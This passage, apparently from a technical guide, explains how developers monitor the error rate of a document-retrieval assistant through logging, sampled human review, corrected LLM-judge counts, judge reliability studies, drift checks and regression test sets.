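| The versions and settings of the model and safeguards | Whether an update came before the error |

The log for an assistant that searches the web should include the text of each page as well as its address, because the page may have changed by the time someone investigates an error.

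The components of an assistant often run on different servers, each with its own log. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that logging across such systems is difficult. Giving every question an identifier that each component records helps a developer reconstruct the steps.

These logs contain sensitive information. An employee who asks about parental leave may reveal a pregnancy, and the time and details of a question can identify someone even if the log omits their name. Deleting logs quickly protects employees, but someone who received the answer "12 weeks" may not discover the error until months later, after the log is gone. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access, delete most logs after a fixed period and keep reviewed cases longer, without names.

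### Which answers to review

People can't check every answer, so they need to check a sample. A random sample is the only simple way to estimate the overall error rate, but it can miss serious problems with rare types of question.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions a month. For 2% of them the documents disagree, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong, which makes 40 wrong answers. If it gets 6% of the other questions wrong, its overall error rate is 6.3%, and fixing all 40 conflict errors would lower that only to 5.9%. A random sample of 300 answers would include about six questions with conflicting documents on average, and there is a 30% chance that it would contain none of the 40 errors.

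The developer therefore also needs a separate sample of each rare input type. Suppose 2% of all questions involve conflicting documents. Reviewers check 100 of these and find 20 errors, then check 300 other questions and find 18. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 9.5%, which is too high because the reviewers deliberately oversampled questions with conflicting documents. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all questions gives the correct figure: 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 6% = 6.3%.

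To draw these samples, a program has to tag questions by type. It could tag a question as "documents disagree" if the retrieved chunks come from two versions of the same handbook. But if the search found only the 2024 paragraph, the log shows no conflict and the program misses a question that the assistant probably got wrong. Reviewers should therefore record the input type in the random sample too, to estimate how many cases the program misses.

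User complaints are a useful third source, but they can't supply an error rate. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others don't report problems because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. Users are also more likely to report errors they can see. An employee notices when the assistant refuses to answer, but has no reason to complain about an answer of "12 weeks" with a correct citation.

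### Correcting a judge model's count

A judge model can grade all 10,000 answers, but the share it flags as wrong is not the error rate, because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct answers. A developer can correct the flagged share if people have labelled enough answers to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

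A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it clears. The flagged answers consist of the errors it catches and the right answers it flags by mistake:

share flagged = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

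Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers, catches 80% of real errors and clears 96% of right answers. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or about 5.3%. For 10,000 answers, this means:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 421 | 105 | 526 |
| Right answers | 379 | 9,095 | 9,474 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The judge wrongly flags only 4% of the right answers, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by so much that nearly half its flags are false.

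With this judge, the uncorrected count is too high if the true error rate is below about 17% and too low if it is above that. The uncorrected count also understates the effect of repairs. If a repair lowered the true error rate from 30% to 5%, the share of flagged answers would fall by 19 percentage points instead of 25.

The corrected error rate can still be very uncertain. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from 100 wrong and 100 right answers that people labelled, the formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 9% for the error rate. Grading more answers with the judge hardly narrows this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from the four right answers out of 100 that the judge wrongly flagged. If the true specificity were 93%, the same 8% flag rate would mean an error rate of only 1.4%.

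Without a judge, hand-labelling 200 random answers would give an interval of roughly 3% to 9% at the same error rate. This judge therefore isn't worth using for a single estimate of a low error rate, but it becomes worthwhile if the developer can reuse the same 200 labels for many months or many types of question. It is also good at finding errors to study, since more than half of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with one in 19 in a random sample.

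Another method estimates the error rate from a random, human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. Suppose people find errors in 6% of the sample, while the judge flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many wrong answers, so the method lowers the 6% estimate by some fraction of the one-point difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that one version of this method, PPI++, remained reliable with weak judges. The method needs fresh labels for answers from the assistant under test, but developers who review a random sample every month already have them.

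### When the correction fails

The formula for correcting the count assumes that the judge flags wrong answers more often than right ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the judge barely meets this condition, the denominator is close to zero and the formula magnifies small errors. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged answers changes the estimated error rate by ten percentage points.

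The formula can also give a negative error rate, such as −1.3% if the judge above flagged only 3% of answers. This could be due to chance, or the judge might now wrongly flag a smaller share of correct answers than it did when people measured its specificity.

A change in the judge's accuracy is harder to notice when the result looks plausible. Suppose a repair removes obvious errors but adds subtle ones, raising the true error rate from 10% to 11%. The judge used to catch 80% of errors but catches only 60% of the new mix. If the formula still uses the 80% sensitivity, it estimates an error rate of 10% before the repair and 8.1% after it, so the assistant appears to have improved when it actually got worse.

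Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, and in biology both were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler applied one set of labels to both models, one comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A developer should therefore label some answers from each version of an assistant before comparing them. Researchers don't always do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its judge on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. In none of the 164 had people written both comments, and the paper says it is plausible but untested that the judge grades such pairs equally well.

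If the judge never flags anything, the formula is no help. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations its automatic check reported no failures, but people who read the conversations confirmed 23 defects.

The judge had detected many such problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, yet none of them failed the check. A conversation failed only if it crashed or broke one of a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected the check to the judge's scores. The judge also had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". This is a company's own study of an assistant without document retrieval, but a judge with no category for over-refusal could misfile errors in the same way. Before trusting a monitor that reports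 no errors, a developer can test it with a few answers known to be wrong.

When people check *n* random answers and find no errors, they can still calculate an upper bound for the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a bound of about 3/*n* for samples of 30 or more. If 100 checks find no errors, the true rate is therefore probably below 3%, and lowering the bound to 0.5% takes 600 checks with no errors. For the six questions with conflicting documents in the random sample, the exact formula gives a bound of 39%, so finding no errors among them would provide almost no reassurance.

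This bound assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the bound after 100 checks is nearly 4%. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently. One found 15 defects and the other 9, with only 8 in common, so human reviewers miss errors too.

### How reliable judge models are

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models with human labels on three general benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness, is the benchmark most like grading an assistant's answers. Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across the judges, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

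A judge that did well on one benchmark did not necessarily do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where judges predict which of two answers people prefer, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank meant little, because all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. A developer will learn more by testing a judge on a few hundred labelled answers from their own assistant.

Norman and colleagues also report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. That can't explain the whole gap, because their estimate of chance agreement, about one third, would give a kappa of about 0.78. They left ties out of the agreement figure but probably not out of kappa, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

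Their results also show that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. But when every pair appeared in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Because this bias can distort comparisons between an old and a new version of an assistant, the developer should run each comparison in both orders.

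Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps less than one might expect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a judge's repeated votes on one benchmark tended to be wrong on the same items, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes contain about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

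Newer or larger judges weren't reliably better either. Yang, Hou and Yang tested six upgrades from one model to the next in its series. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a clear gain, and only on two of the benchmarks. One of their experiments also shows why a developer should store the judge's full response. When their software couldn't read a verdict in the first round of a debate between two judges, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and they kept no record of how often this happened. In monitoring, software that counts unreadable verdicts as "no error" would lower the reported error rate without anyone noticing.

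A judge can also ignore the reference answer it is supposed to use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same kind. The judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training.

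Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but their results suggest it depends on the model. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points. On the science questions, a version of Qwen 3 that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the version that doesn't.

A judge model may mark an outdated answer as correct even when the reference answer is up to date. This risk is probably small for a company's own leave policy, which the judge learned little about in training. It is greater for public facts that have changed since the judge was trained, such as a benefit rate or a prime minister's name.

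### Grading without reference answers

Most questions that users ask have no reference answer. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* proposes a method called Q-CARE that doesn't need one. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into single claims. It then checks which chunks answer each sub-question, which claims address that sub-question, and which chunks support each claim.

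Three scores describe the answer. Completeness is the share of sub-questions that the answer fully addresses, conciseness is the share of claims that help address them, and verifiableness is the share of claims that the retrieved chunks support. Suppose the assistant uses the 2024 handbook to answer the three-part question about leave with "12 weeks, and your manager approves it". Completeness is 2/3 because the answer omits part-time staff, conciseness is 1, and verifiableness is 1/2 because no chunk supports the invented claim about the manager. The outdated "12 weeks" doesn't lower any score, because the old handbook supports it.

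As with RAGAS, a correct abstention may lose marks, because "The handbooks don't name an approver" doesn't answer the sub-question and no single chunk supports it. The ideal answer to all three parts could then score only 2/3 for both completeness and verifiableness. A developer would have to add a rule that accepts an answer when it correctly says the evidence is missing.

The developer also can't tell from Q-CARE's two retrieval scores whether passages on one part of a question have crowded out passages on the others. Each chunk gets a mark for the share of sub-questions it answers, and the scores depend on the average mark and on whether the chunks with the highest marks come first. Three chunks that all state the number of weeks therefore get the same scores as three that each answer a different part. The developer can detect the problem from the same checks by counting the sub-questions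 that at least one chunk answers.

According to the paper, Q-CARE's scores match human judgements better than those of four other methods. Three annotators agreed well on the individual checks, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.89. But the annotators followed the same steps as Q-CARE, so these results can't show whether Q-CARE's definition of a good answer matches what users need.

### Finding out what has changed

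An error rate can change because the documents, the questions, the assistant or the judge has changed. Companies that host models sometimes update them without notice, so Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks. A developer can separate these causes by repeating a few checks each month, each keeping different things fixed.

| Check | What stays the same | Likely cause if the result changes |
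|---|---|---|
| The judge grades a stored set of answers again | Questions, documents and answers | The judge |
| The assistant answers fixed questions from a frozen copy of the documents, and people grade the answers | Questions and documents | The model, the search or a safeguard |
| The assistant answers the same questions from the current documents | Questions | The documents, if the previous check shows no change |
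| People grade a random sample of new questions | Only the grading rules | The questions, if the other checks show no change |

An assistant's overall error rate can rise just because the mix of questions changes. If it gets multi-part questions wrong more often than single ones, and multi-part questions become more common, the overall rate rises even though the assistant answers both kinds as well as before. Comparing the error rate for each type of question avoids this confusion.

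Participants in the NIST workshops also saw a need for baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review. Both have to allow for chance. If the true error rate stays at 6% and people review 300 answers a month, the number of errors will usually be between 10 and 26, so a month with 24 errors does not prove that the rate has changed. An alarm that responds only to clear changes in one month will miss gradual changes, so the developer should also compare longer periods, such as quarters.

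### A regression set built from past failures

A regression set is a fixed collection of questions that the developer runs again after every change to check that old errors haven't returned. Past failures are a good source of questions. Each entry needs the question, a frozen copy of the documents and a rule for what counts as a correct answer. For the leave question, the rule might require the answer to state 16 weeks, say yes for part-time staff and name no approver.

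Defects can return after they are fixed. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed a later set of conversations with the ordering assistant, they found several defects that developers had already fixed. They call automatic judging a "regression floor", meaning that it is good at catching known defects but can't replace human review.

One successful run doesn't prove that a repair worked. If the assistant gives a wrong answer in one run out of ten, it has a 90% chance of passing the next run even if the repair did nothing. The chance of it passing every run despite a failed repair falls to about 5% after 29 runs.

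The test set should also include questions that the assistant already answers correctly. If it contains only questions that the assistant answered with invented information, a developer could pass every test by making the assistant refuse more often.

The greater danger is that developers gradually fit the assistant to the stored questions. They might add an instruction that corrects the answer to one stored question but doesn't help an employee who words the question differently. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised Goodhart's law in this context, which says that a measure tends to stop being informative once people try to control it. The Romanian agency's regular test had this weakness, since it gave a perfect score while the answers still lacked more than half of the important names.

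To detect this, a developer can write several versions of each question and hide some of them from the people who make the repairs. If the assistant passes the visible versions much more often than the hidden ones, the repairs are too narrow. New random samples provide a second check, because a real improvement should eventually lower the error rate there too. Someone also has to update the rules when the facts change, or the regression test will eventually mark a correct answer wrong because the old rule still requires 16 weeks.
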